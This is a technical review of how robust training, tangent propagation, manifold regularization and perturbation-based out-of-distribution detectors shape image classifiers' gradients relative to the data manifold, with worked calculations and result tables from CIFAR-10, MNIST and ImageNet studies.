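$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

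Srinivas and colleagues argue that every term on the right is tangent to the data manifold, because the densities $p(x\mid j)$ define that manifold. All the classes have the same gradient on the distractor pixels, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the distractor parts cancel and the remaining gradient lies on the signal manifold.

The proof needs more assumptions than the paper states. If the data lie exactly on a thin surface, the densities are zero everywhere else and have no gradient in normal directions. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use slightly noisy data, which have a density everywhere. But Stanczuk and colleagues prove that with little noise, the gradient of the log density points towards the manifold, which is a normal direction. These normal parts cancel if all classes share one surface, but not if the classes lie on separate surfaces. Suppose cats lie on the plane $z=0$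 and dogs on $z=1$, with the same distribution along the planes and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ along $z$. The log odds of "cat" are then

$$\frac{(z-1)^2 - z^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1-2z}{2\sigma^2},$$

so the optimal classifier's gradient is entirely normal to both planes.

The distractor parts may not cancel either. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe two measurements, $x_1 = y + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $y$ is the label and $\eta$ is independent noise. $x_2$ counts as a distractor because it is independent of the label. But $x_1 - x_2$ equals the label, so the best classifier is just as steep along $x_2$ as along $x_1$. Similarly, a patch of background in a photograph could reveal the lighting and help a classifier judge an animal's colour. The distractor parts do cancel if the signal and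 the distractor are independent within each class, which is a stronger condition than the distractor being independent of the label.

### Why a uniform penalty has uneven effects

Common forms of robust training treat all input directions alike. For example, one can add a penalty $\lambda\|g\|^2$ to the loss. This penalty splits into a tangent and a normal part:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\|Pg\|^2 + \lambda\|(I-P)g\|^2.$$

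Reducing the tangent part of the gradient eventually makes the labels harder to fit, but reducing the normal part does not, because the data contain no variation in the normal directions.

A small calculation shows the consequences. Suppose the data lie on $z=0$, the target is $x$, and $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Fitting $ax+cz$ with a gradient penalty means minimizing

$$(a-1)^2 + \lambda(a^2+c^2).$$

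After 1,000 steps of gradient descent with step size 0.1, starting from $c=5$, the result is:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Slope along $x$ | Slope along $z$ | Tangent share | Squared error on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 4% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 4.1 | 6% | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 68% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0 | 100% | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.25 |

Training ends before the smallest penalty can remove the normal slope. A moderate penalty removes most of it and barely worsens the fit. The largest penalty also halves the slope needed to fit the target.

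The effect does not require a perfectly thin manifold. If the data have standard deviation $s$ along some direction and the target has slope 1 there, the best penalized slope is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, this is 0.99 for $s=1$ but 0.01 for $s=0.01$. The penalty first flattens the model's response along directions with little variation. It also flattens the response to realistic changes that don't affect the label, which could be how a gradient comes to lie on the signal manifold.

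This reasoning assumes that a network can change its tangent and normal slopes separately. A linear classifier on the square loop described earlier cannot, because the same horizontal slope is tangent to some sides and normal to others. Srinivas and colleagues offer no proof for real networks, and they note that their argument is inexact when the signal manifold differs from the data manifold.

### Three regimes on CIFAR-10

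To test the explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with noisy inputs and with adversarial examples. They varied the strength of each method and used ten random seeds. In a supplementary experiment, they penalized the change in output under noise. They took the tangent spaces from an autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions, then projected random noise onto the tangent or the normal space and measured how much it changed the output.

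All the methods produced the same sequence as their strength increased:

- **Weak robustness:** The network is accurate but more sensitive to normal noise than to tangent noise. Its sensitivity to normal noise falls as robust training gets stronger.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** Normal noise now has less effect than tangent noise. Sensitivity to tangent noise has hardly changed, and the network is still accurate.
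- **Excessive robustness:** Sensitivity to tangent noise also falls, and accuracy drops steeply with it.

Srinivas and colleagues conclude that robustness benchmarks should distinguish between the two kinds of noise, and that a network should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

The point where normal noise becomes less harmful than tangent noise depends on the length of the noise. Under their definition, with 128 tangent directions out of 3,072, the normal part of a random vector has 23 times the expected squared length of the tangent part, and the two parts have equal effects when the tangent share is 50%. In the experiment, however, they describe perturbations "of a fixed size" and give the sizes as total lengths, so they appear to have rescaled both kinds of noise to the same length. The effects are then equal when the average squared slope per direction is equal, at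 a tangent share of

$$\frac{128}{3{,}072} \approx 4.2\%.$$

This is only the chance level, so the crossing shows that the robust networks are less sensitive per normal direction, but not that their total normal sensitivity is lower. The trend itself does not depend on the rescaling, because normal sensitivity fell while tangent sensitivity stayed about the same.

The result for ordinary training is also puzzling because the tangent and normal noise had the same length. If the normal noise has more effect, the tangent share of the gradient should be below chance. But Bordt and colleagues found a share of 7.3% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, above their chance level of 4.7%. Their different architecture and use of reconstructed images may explain the discrepancy. The tangent and normal noise may also have been too large for the gradient to predict its effect.

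### Comparison with diffusion models

Srinivas and colleagues also needed a measure of how meaningful a gradient looks. They compared it with the score, the gradient of the log density of images, which a diffusion model estimates from its denoised image $D(x,\sigma)$ as

$$\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

They compared the two using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity from the internal activations of an image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked in the Bayes-aligned regime and then fell. It also rose with robustness on ImageNet. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, they also trained excessively robust networks, for which both similarity and accuracy fell.

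A rising tangent share alone does not explain the fall at the end, because in the calculation above the share stays at 100% under the largest penalty. The fall may happen because a strong penalty leaves only the directions with the most variation, so the gradient loses its detail.

The CIFAR-10 comparison has a more basic problem. In the main version, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit gradients of all ten classes. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn against relying on logit gradients because, as explained earlier, adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The sum of the logits can therefore be any function without changing the probabilities. A version that used only the predicted class gave similar results but has the same weakness.

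As Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge, the score is also an imperfect proxy for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier. It includes the distractor, and it points off the manifold when the noise is small. High visual similarity between a gradient and the score is therefore evidence that the gradient resembles image structure, but not that it lies in the tangent space.

One experiment tested the signal manifold separately by placing the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit and adding noise to either the digit or the letter. The letter was the same in every image, so it was irrelevant to the label. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was larger in an adversarially trained network. This supports the idea that robust training suppresses responses to irrelevant regions. The experiment doesn't compare tangent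 and normal directions, because random pixel noise on either character is mostly normal to the data manifold.

### Does aligning the gradients make a network robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They trained classifiers on unperturbed images and added a loss for each class $i$,

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla f_i(x),\,t_i(x)\big),$$

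where $t_i(x)$ is a target direction that should make the image look more like class $i$. Their simplest targets point from the image to an example or to the average image of the class. Their best ones subtract a diffusion model's score for all images from its score for class $i$. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of $\log p(i\mid x)$ for a noisy image, which makes it a better estimate of the Bayes-optimal gradient than the score alone.

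They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. These are their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | No attack | Total length up to 0.5 | Each pixel value up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned with diffusion scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, total length limited | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
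| Adversarial, pixel changes limited | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Alignment made the networks far more robust but lowered their ordinary accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. With a transformer, and on a dataset with only 5,000 training images, alignment with diffusion scores beat adversarial training on ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks of limited total length. Adding the alignment loss to adversarial training improved robustness further.

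The new loss constrains only the gradient's direction, so its effect on robustness is not obvious. One explanation, from the off-manifold account, is that if the labels fix the tangent part, aligning the gradient with the manifold has to shrink the normal part. For example, raising the tangent share from 7% to 50% would shorten the whole gradient by a factor of 2.7.

The result for class averages has a simpler explanation. If $r_i$ is the average image of class $i$, the target direction $r_i-x$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac12\|x-r_i\|^2$. A network whose logits are these functions picks the class with the nearest average, and the difference between any two of its logits is linear in $x$. The alignment loss therefore trains the network towards a simple classifier, which may be robust whether or not its gradients follow the manifold.

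A network's gradients can also look meaningful when the network is not very robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports this for networks that were trained against very small perturbations and were about as accurate as ordinary networks. This is possible because a gradient can point in a realistic direction and still be large enough for a small step to change the network's answer.

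*DeepDefense* (2025) aligns the gradient of the loss with the input image $x$, so that small changes at right angles to $x$ have no first-order effect on the loss. A useful classifier cannot have this alignment everywhere, because the loss for each label would then depend only on the length of $x$, and the network could not distinguish two images of equal length.

### Explanations without a manifold

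Srinivas and Fleuret propose that gradients look meaningful when a classifier contains an implicit model of the data. One can read its logits as unnormalized log densities,

$$p(x\mid i) \propto e^{f_i(x)},$$

so that $\nabla f_i$ is the score of class $i$. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, training this implicit density to match the data made the gradients more structured and explanatory, and reducing the match had the opposite effect. Their training objective includes the squared length of the gradient, which suggests a link with robust training, but they leave that link as a conjecture. This explanation is compatible with the manifold account. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier's gradients are tangent if its implicit density matches data concentrated uniformly around a manifold.

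A newer explanation concerns sparsity. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study attacks that may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. To first order, the largest change such an attack can make to an output is

$$\varepsilon\sum_j |g_j|.$$

Penalizing this sum favours gradients with many entries near zero, which make cleaner heat maps. They prove a convergence result for a variant of adversarial training on ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the network width grow and the attacks shrink, solutions converge to an optimal classifier. Among optimal classifiers, it has the smallest combination of this sum, averaged over the data, and a measure of complexity. They assume that the data have positive density throughout the input region, so the theorem does not require the data to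 lie on a manifold.

In experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even small attack limits made the gradients sparser, but adversarial training that limited the perturbation's total length did not. Srinivas and colleagues still obtained meaningful gradients with that second kind of training, so sparsity cannot be the whole explanation. Both accounts, however, describe a penalty that selects the flattest function among those that fit the data about equally well.

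Researchers already rely on these gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to find realistic changes that would alter a classifier's answer. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a robust classifier to guide an image generator, on the grounds that adversarial training prevents arbitrary gradients. This is only partly true, because the attack follows the gradient of the loss and so does not constrain a function added equally to all the logits. The gradients of individual logits can therefore still be arbitrary.

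Alignment may also reduce privacy. Peng and colleagues link it to greater vulnerability to model inversion, in which an attacker uses a classifier's gradients to reconstruct what its training data looked like. The visual appeal of robust gradients may not extend beyond images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that the features learned by adversarial training on other kinds of data do not match human-perceptible patterns in the same way, and that such training can even make explanations less faithful.

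## Can training be made to control sensitivity direction by direction?

Training can make a network less sensitive along chosen directions by penalizing its derivatives along them. Penalizing tangent directions helps if moving along them leaves the label unchanged, but otherwise it can erase differences between classes. Penalizing normal directions makes the network more stable when inputs leave the data manifold, usually with little effect on inputs that stay on it. The main difficulty is finding the right directions for real data.

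### Two different aims

Suppose again that all the data lie on the plane $z=0$ and the target is $x$. This time there are only two labelled examples, $(1,1,0)$ with target 1 and $(-1,-1,0)$ with target −1. A linear model $ax+by+cz$ fits both whenever $a+b=1$. Gradient descent starts from $a=b=0$ and $c=5$, with a penalty on at most one of the slopes. To compare the results, let new data have independent $x$ and $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1, then add noise of variance 0.01 to every coordinate:

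| Penalized slope | Trained function | Squared error on new data | Extra error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5x+0.5y+5z$ | 0.5 | 0.255 |
| Along $y$ | $x+5z$ | 0 | 0.26 |
| Along $x$ | $y+5z$ | 2 | 0.26 |
| Along $z$ | $0.5x+0.5y$ | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Both $x$ and $y$ are tangent directions. Flattening the function along $y$ adds information that the two labels don't provide. Flattening it along $x$ fits the labelled examples equally well but quadruples the error on new data. Flattening it along the normal direction $z$ doesn't change it on the plane but removes almost all of the error caused by noise.

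### Tangent propagation

Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, penalized sensitivity to changes that are known not to matter, such as small shifts and rotations of a digit. As an image $x$ rotates by an angle $\alpha$, the rotated image $s(\alpha,x)$ traces a curve through pixel space. The velocity of this curve at $\alpha=0$ is a tangent vector $t$. To compute it, one rotates the image by a small angle, subtracts the original and divides by the angle. With tangent vectors $t_1,\dots,t_k$ for $k$ transformations, the penalty is

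$$\mu\sum_{i=1}^k \|J(x)\,t_i\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ sets its strength.

Take an image with five pixels in a row, $x=(0,1,2,1,0)$. Moving it to the right by a fraction $\alpha$ of a pixel mixes each pixel with its left neighbour:

$$s(\alpha,x) = (0,\;1-\alpha,\;2-\alpha,\;1+\alpha,\;\alpha), \qquad t=(0,-1,-1,1,1).$$

Tangent propagation penalizes a function that reads only the middle pixel, because its slope along $t$ is −1, but not the sum of the second and fourth pixels, whose slope is 0. This sum stays at 2 as the image shifts by one pixel, but falls to 1 after a shift of two pixels. Tangent propagation controls only the effect of very small shifts, so it does not guarantee that the output stays the same under large ones.

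Moving the example image to the left gives a different tangent vector, $(-1,-1,1,1,0)$, because the curve has a kink at the original image. Simard and colleagues blur the images slightly to smooth such curves.

Since derivatives are linear, a network that is insensitive to small horizontal and vertical shifts is also insensitive to small diagonal ones. Six tangent vectors are enough to cover all small combinations of shifting, rotating, scaling and stretching an image. But *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) points out that the computation grows in proportion to the number of transformations.

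The usual alternative is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. If $\alpha$ is random with mean 0 and a small variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error for one output is approximately

$$(f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2(\nabla f\cdot t)^2 + \sigma^2(f(x)-y)\,\frac{d^2 f(s(\alpha,x))}{d\alpha^2},$$

with the second derivative taken at $\alpha=0$. Once the network fits the example, the last term vanishes and leaves a tangent penalty of strength $\sigma^2$. Augmentation with larger transformations also covers parts of the curve that the tangent vector misses.

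Simard and colleagues argued that networks learn slowly from augmented data because the altered copies are so similar to the originals. In a small problem with one input, tangent propagation needed 1,300 passes through the training set and augmentation needed 8,000. This result is weak evidence about large image networks, but it shows why the method was attractive in 1991.

Tangent propagation can also lower the tangent share of the gradient, because it shrinks part of $Pg$ and does not act on $(I-P)g$. Robust training usually raises the share. A high tangent share does not show that a classifier is good, because some of the tangent sensitivity may be to irrelevant changes.

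### The manifold tangent classifier

One can list the harmless transformations of a digit, but not those of most other data. Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues (2011), in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, learned the tangent directions from unlabelled examples instead. They used a contractive autoencoder, whose encoder $h$ and decoder $r$ minimize

$$\|x-r(h(x))\|^2 + \lambda\|J_h(x)\|_F^2.$$

Here $J_h$ is the Jacobian of the encoder. The penalty reduces the encoder's sensitivity in every direction, but accurate reconstruction requires the encoder to distinguish neighbouring training examples. The encoder therefore remains sensitive mainly along directions in which the data vary. A singular value decomposition of $J_h(x)$ gives perpendicular input directions, ordered by how strongly the encoder responds to them, and the leading ones serve as estimated tangents to the data manifold.

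The full method has three steps:

1. Train one or more contractive autoencoder layers without labels. Rifai and colleagues also penalized changes in the Jacobian between an example and noisy copies of it.
2. Extract the leading tangent directions at each training example. For the full MNIST dataset, they used 15.
3. Add an output layer and train the whole network on the labels, with a tangent propagation penalty along the extracted directions.

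The encoder and the classifier thus receive opposite treatment, because the encoder has to respond to the tangent directions and the classifier has to ignore them. On MNIST, most of the learned tangents looked like small shifts and rotations. These were the test errors, in percent:

| Labelled digits | Ordinary network | Convolutional network | Contractive pretraining only | With tangent penalty |
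|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.81 | 22.98 | 13.47 | 12.03 |
| 1,000 | 10.70 | 6.45 | 4.77 | 3.64 |
| 3,000 | 6.04 | 3.35 | 3.22 | 2.57 |
| All | 1.60 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.81 |

The error of 0.81% was a record at the time for methods without built-in knowledge of images. The last two columns isolate the effect of the tangent penalty, which removed 11% of the errors with 100 labels and 20–24% with more labels. With 100 labels, most of the improvement came from pretraining. The evidence for photographs is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the learned tangents raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier only from 25.4% to 26.5%.

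The method assumes that different classes lie on separate manifolds. If a single connected manifold contained two classes, a network whose output did not change along any tangent direction at any point would have to give both classes the same output. In practice, the penalty applies only at the training examples and along a few directions, so the output can still change between examples.

### Manifold regularization

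Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, avoid estimating tangents by comparing neighbouring examples. Their ideal penalty is the average of $\|Pg\|^2$ over the data. They approximate it with

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,(f(x_i)-f(x_j))^2,$$

where $n$ counts labelled and unlabelled examples together. The weight $W_{ij}$ is large for close neighbours and zero for pairs that are not neighbours. Write $\mathbf f$ for the list of outputs and $D$ for the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $W$. The sum then equals $2\,\mathbf f^\top L\,\mathbf f$, where $L=D-W$ is called the graph Laplacian.

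If the examples form two clusters with no links between them, the penalty is zero for a function that is +1 on one cluster and −1 on the other, but large for a function that changes within a cluster. The penalty therefore pushes the border between classes into gaps in the data, and unlabelled examples can help locate those gaps.

Belkin and colleagues tested this on scanned digits with 50 labelled and 1,957 unlabelled images. The penalty lowered the error of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, from 23.6% to 12.7%. On spoken letters, with labels for only one speaker, the error fell from 28.6% to 24.5% for the unlabelled speakers in the training set and from 36.9% to 33.7% for a separate group. Niyogi (2013) proved in *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning* that, for one family of problems, no method using labelled data alone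 can learn effectively, but a method that is given the manifold needs relatively few labels.

Neighbours can also have different labels. In *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018) examined 500 CIFAR-10 images and found that most had more neighbours from other classes than from their own. A graph based on pixel distances would push the classifier to give similar outputs for images from different classes, the same mistake as flattening the function along $x$ in the opening example.

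Belkin and colleagues add a second penalty on the complexity of the function over the whole input space, because a finite sample doesn't determine the function away from the manifold. Yet they call smoothness in the normal direction "irrelevant to classification or regression". This is right for inputs that stay on the manifold, but adversarial examples show that a classifier can fail badly when inputs leave it.

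### A version for deep networks

Photographs are usually too far apart for neighbouring training images to reveal the shape of the manifold. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, therefore compare perturbed copies of the same image. They draw a random pattern $\rho$ that changes every pixel value by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=8/255$, and penalize

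$$\|f(x+\rho)-f(x-\rho)\|^2.$$

By the noise formula, this penalty's expected value is about $4\varepsilon^2\|J\|_F^2$, so it treats all directions alike, despite its origin in manifold regularization. Since random noise is mostly normal to the manifold, in practice the penalty mainly reduces sensitivity in normal directions.

Jin and Rinard also penalize differences between the on-off patterns of the hidden units at $x+\rho$ and $x-\rho$, which favours larger linear regions around the data. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel value:

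| Training | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Output penalty only | 34.7% | 20.1% |
| On-off penalty only | 90.2% | 24.9% |
| Both penalties | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| Adversarial training, earlier result | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The output penalty alone made the network much less accurate. Combining it with the on-off penalty gave the best resistance of the three. Under the stronger AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 36.9%. Adversarial training did better in both columns, but it took 80 hours, compared with 3 hours for Jin and Rinard's training.

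### Separate penalties for tangent and normal directions

A penalty on $\|J(I-P)\|_F^2$ would target only the normal directions, but it requires a good estimate of $P$. Yu and colleagues came close to this with a form of virtual adversarial training. The ordinary version finds the small perturbation that most changes the network's probabilities and penalizes that change, which requires no labels. Yu and colleagues used one perturbation along the manifold and another off it, each with its own size limit. They took the tangents from a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that can also generate new examples.

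Their normal perturbation is only approximately normal. Requiring it to be perpendicular to every tangent direction was too costly, so they only encouraged it to be perpendicular to the tangent perturbation they had already found. They obtained these test errors, in percent, without augmentation on the two photograph datasets:

| Dataset and number of labels | All directions together | Tangent only | Normal only | Tangent and normal |
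|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 | 27.69 | 26.45 | 27.83 | 23.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 | 14.51 | 14.02 | 15.44 | 12.86 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 1,000 | 4.28 | 5.62 | 4.05 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 13.15 | 13.87 | 15.91 | 12.06 |

Using both penalties together worked best every time. When only one was used, the tangent penalty did better on clothing images and CIFAR-10, and the normal penalty did better on house numbers. The comparison with ordinary virtual adversarial training is less reliable on CIFAR-10, because the figure for that method comes from an earlier paper that preprocessed the images differently.

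All of these errors were measured on unperturbed images, where a purely normal penalty should make little difference. Yu and colleagues say the penalty helps because noise moves real images slightly off the manifold. But part of the benefit could come from tangent directions that remained in their "normal" perturbation.

Weight decay, described earlier, can also reduce normal sensitivity without such a penalty. So can projecting every input onto the estimated manifold before classifying it, which removes normal sensitivity entirely if the manifold is flat and the projection is exact. But projection discards whatever the estimate misses, as happened with the MNIST digits projected onto 28 dimensions.

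### When normal flattening does harm

Normal directions can carry information about the class. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2024) gives an example in which two classes lie on noisy circles at different heights. The vertical direction is normal to both circles, but height separates the classes perfectly. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 56% to 77% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 100% to 92%.

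They propose to train only on those adversarial examples that have a relatively large tangent part. In every batch, they keep the half with the largest tangent parts and replace the rest with unperturbed images. In the example with the circles, this raised ordinary accuracy to 96% and accuracy under attack to 79%. The gains on images were smaller:

| Dataset and training | No attack | AutoAttack |
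|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 81.5% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10, selected by tangent part | 83.5% | 36.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 49.9% | 25.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, selected by tangent part | 53.2% | 25.1% |

Training on unperturbed images half the time could raise ordinary accuracy by itself, so these gains do not establish that the tangent part is the right criterion. Yi and colleagues ran a better test on points from a hemisphere with known tangents, mapped into 100 to 400 dimensions. They compared their rule with its reverse, which perturbs the same number of examples but keeps those with the smallest tangent parts. Their rule gave higher accuracy with and without attacks in every setting they tried.

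Their theoretical argument is weaker. It bounds the difference in error between clean and adversarial data by four times the total variation distance, which measures how little the two distributions overlap. If the clean data lie exactly on a manifold and every adversarial example lies off it, this distance is 1, its maximum, however small the perturbations are. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because the difference cannot exceed 1.

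On a curved manifold such as a Swiss roll, a sheet curled into a spiral, a step normal to the surface can end on the next layer, where the correct output may be different. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) therefore adds noise that follows the surface. The paper shows that noise projected onto the tangent space penalizes only the tangent part of the gradient, as long as the network fits the data and the noise is small. For larger steps, the method bends the noise along the surface so that the new point stays on it. This improved generalization on strongly curved surfaces in three dimensions. But it leaves normal sensitivity unpenalized, so it does not address noise that moves inputs off the surface.

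If nobody knows which directions will matter, a penalty in all directions is safer than one in the wrong directions. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, proves this for a linear model. If the penalty misses a direction in which inputs will later vary, no increase in its strength removes the resulting change in the output. An equal penalty in every direction, with strength $\lambda$ and scale $c$, divides the expected squared change by

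$$(1+2\lambda c)^2.$$

With $\lambda=c=1$, only a ninth remains. But the same penalty reduces every useful slope to a third, and in the limit of large $\lambda$ the model is perfectly stable only because its output no longer depends on its input. The theorem supports a moderate penalty as a default, but it does not show how much that penalty reduces accuracy.

### Tangents from generative models

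Researchers have since used models other than the contractive autoencoder to learn tangents. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) got tangents from a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained to fool a second network, and used them for tangent propagation. Yi and colleagues got theirs from an ordinary autoencoder.

The results depend on how well the manifold is estimated. Yu and colleagues tested this on two rings with six labelled points and 3,000 unlabelled ones. Ordinary virtual adversarial training had an error of 23.8%. Their method reduced it to 12.5% with a rough manifold from an autoencoder and to 9.9% with the true manifold. On images, a variational autoencoder worked better than an adversarial generator that produced more detailed pictures. They suspect that the variety of directions a generator covers matters more than the sharpness of its images.

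Recent work applies the same geometry to image generation. *GeoEdit* uses its tangent estimates to edit images and bounds their error. *ManifoldGD* (2026) uses a diffusion model to make small synthetic training sets. At each step, it removes the normal part of the correction that pulls an image towards the centre of its class, which keeps the images more varied. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, small neighbourhoods often contained too few examples for a reliable tangent estimate. The method worked best with only three tangent directions, far fewer than any dimension estimate for ImageNet. A classifier penalty that treated all other directions as normal would probably suppress sensitivity to many realistic changes.

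Generators can also suppress normal changes without an explicit projection. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) studies a generator that gradually moves random noise towards the data. After random changes to the starting noise, the generator still produced valid MNIST digits, which differed mainly along the edges of the strokes. These differences had about 100 main directions, within the range of the earlier diffusion-based estimates for MNIST. When the change was made three quarters of the way through generation, the effective number of directions was 181, because the generator had less time to remove the normal part. Anyone using such a generator to supply tangents for a classifier would therefore have to decide whether the additional directions are realistic variation to preserve or off-manifold noise to suppress.

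## Can sensitivity flag unfamiliar inputs?

A network trained to sort photographs into animals and vehicles will also label an X-ray as one or the other, often with high confidence. If networks are less sensitive near their training data than elsewhere, a large response to a small change in the input should reveal that the input is unfamiliar. This works in some settings, but simple distances between internal features usually work about as well or better. Very far from the data, the method can fail completely, because the output probabilities there hardly change when the input does.

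An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input can still lie on the data manifold. A photograph of a horse is unfamiliar to a network trained only on cats and dogs, but it is still a natural image. The difference in sensitivity between data and off-manifold points therefore gives little reason to expect sensitivity to flag the horse.

### How to grade a detector

A detector gives each input a score and accepts the input as familiar if the score is above a threshold. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. Suppose three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar image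 scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

Another common measure is the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The standard baseline for both measures uses the network's highest class probability as the score.

### ODIN: raising the confidence

The best-known method that perturbs the input is ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It has three steps:

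1. Divide all logits by a temperature $T$, often 1,000, before applying the softmax. Call the highest resulting probability $S(x)$.
2. Change every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $S$.
3. Run the network on the changed image $\tilde x$ and use $S(\tilde x)$ as the score.

To first order,

$$\ln S(\tilde x) \approx \ln S(x) + \varepsilon\sum_j \left|\frac{\partial \ln S(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|.$$

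The second step therefore helps if the gradient is larger at familiar images, the opposite of what the flat-near-data picture predicts. Liang and colleagues found that a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 tended to have larger gradients at CIFAR-10 test images than at most unfamiliar images, even when their softmax scores were the same.

Softmax saturation cannot explain this result, because the high temperature nearly removes it. If $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit, the gradient of $\ln S$ is

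$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\nabla f_{\max} - \sum_j p_j\nabla f_j\Big).$$

At $T=1{,}000$ all the probabilities $p_j$ are nearly equal, so this is almost exactly the slope of the largest logit relative to the average logit, divided by $T$. In this network, the logits were steeper at familiar images, possibly because the largest logit also stood out more there. In a ReLU network without biases, $f(x)=J(x)\,x$, so for inputs of the same length, larger logits require larger gradients.

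With CIFAR-10 images as familiar, ODIN lowered the false acceptance rate on cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs from 34.7% to 4.3%. It helped much less when the familiar and unfamiliar images were of the same kind. With 80 of CIFAR-100's classes as familiar and the other 20 as unfamiliar, the rate fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

The original experiments also used 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, although users of a real detector would not know in advance what unfamiliar inputs it will receive. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses $\varepsilon$ without any unfamiliar images.

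### PRO: lowering the confidence

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test the original hope more directly. Their method, PRO, takes several small steps that lower a confidence score $g$ and keeps the lowest value it finds:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla g(x_t)), \qquad g^*(x) = \min_t g(x_t).$$

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the same perturbation changed the confidence more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

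That alone does not show that the logits are steeper at unfamiliar images, because softmax saturation has the same effect. With two classes, a step that lowers the logit by 1 lowers the probability by 0.00008 if the logit starts at 10, but by 0.15 if it starts at 2.

The effect on detection is better evidence. If the step lowered every logit by the same amount, the order of the images would stay the same, and so would the AUROC and the false acceptance rate, though only approximately with more than two classes. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the highest probability as the score and CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar inputs, PRO lowered the false acceptance rate from 53% to 38% but raised the AUROC only from 87.2% to 88.2%. Familiar and unfamiliar images do seem to differ in sensitivity beyond what confidence explains, but the difference is small on average and matters mainly for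 images near the threshold.

Chen and colleagues expected PRO to work better on robust networks. If a network's average loss on familiar images stays below $E$ under the worst allowed perturbation, its average worst-case probability for the true class is above $e^{-E}$, which is 0.90 for $E=0.1$. No similar bound holds for unfamiliar images, because training never makes the network robust there. The best version of PRO reached an average AUROC of 95.0% on one robust CIFAR-10 network, compared with 91.8% on the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues describe the robust network as adversarially trained, but they chose it for its accuracy on corrupted images and had only one trained copy, so it is unclear which kind of robustness helped.

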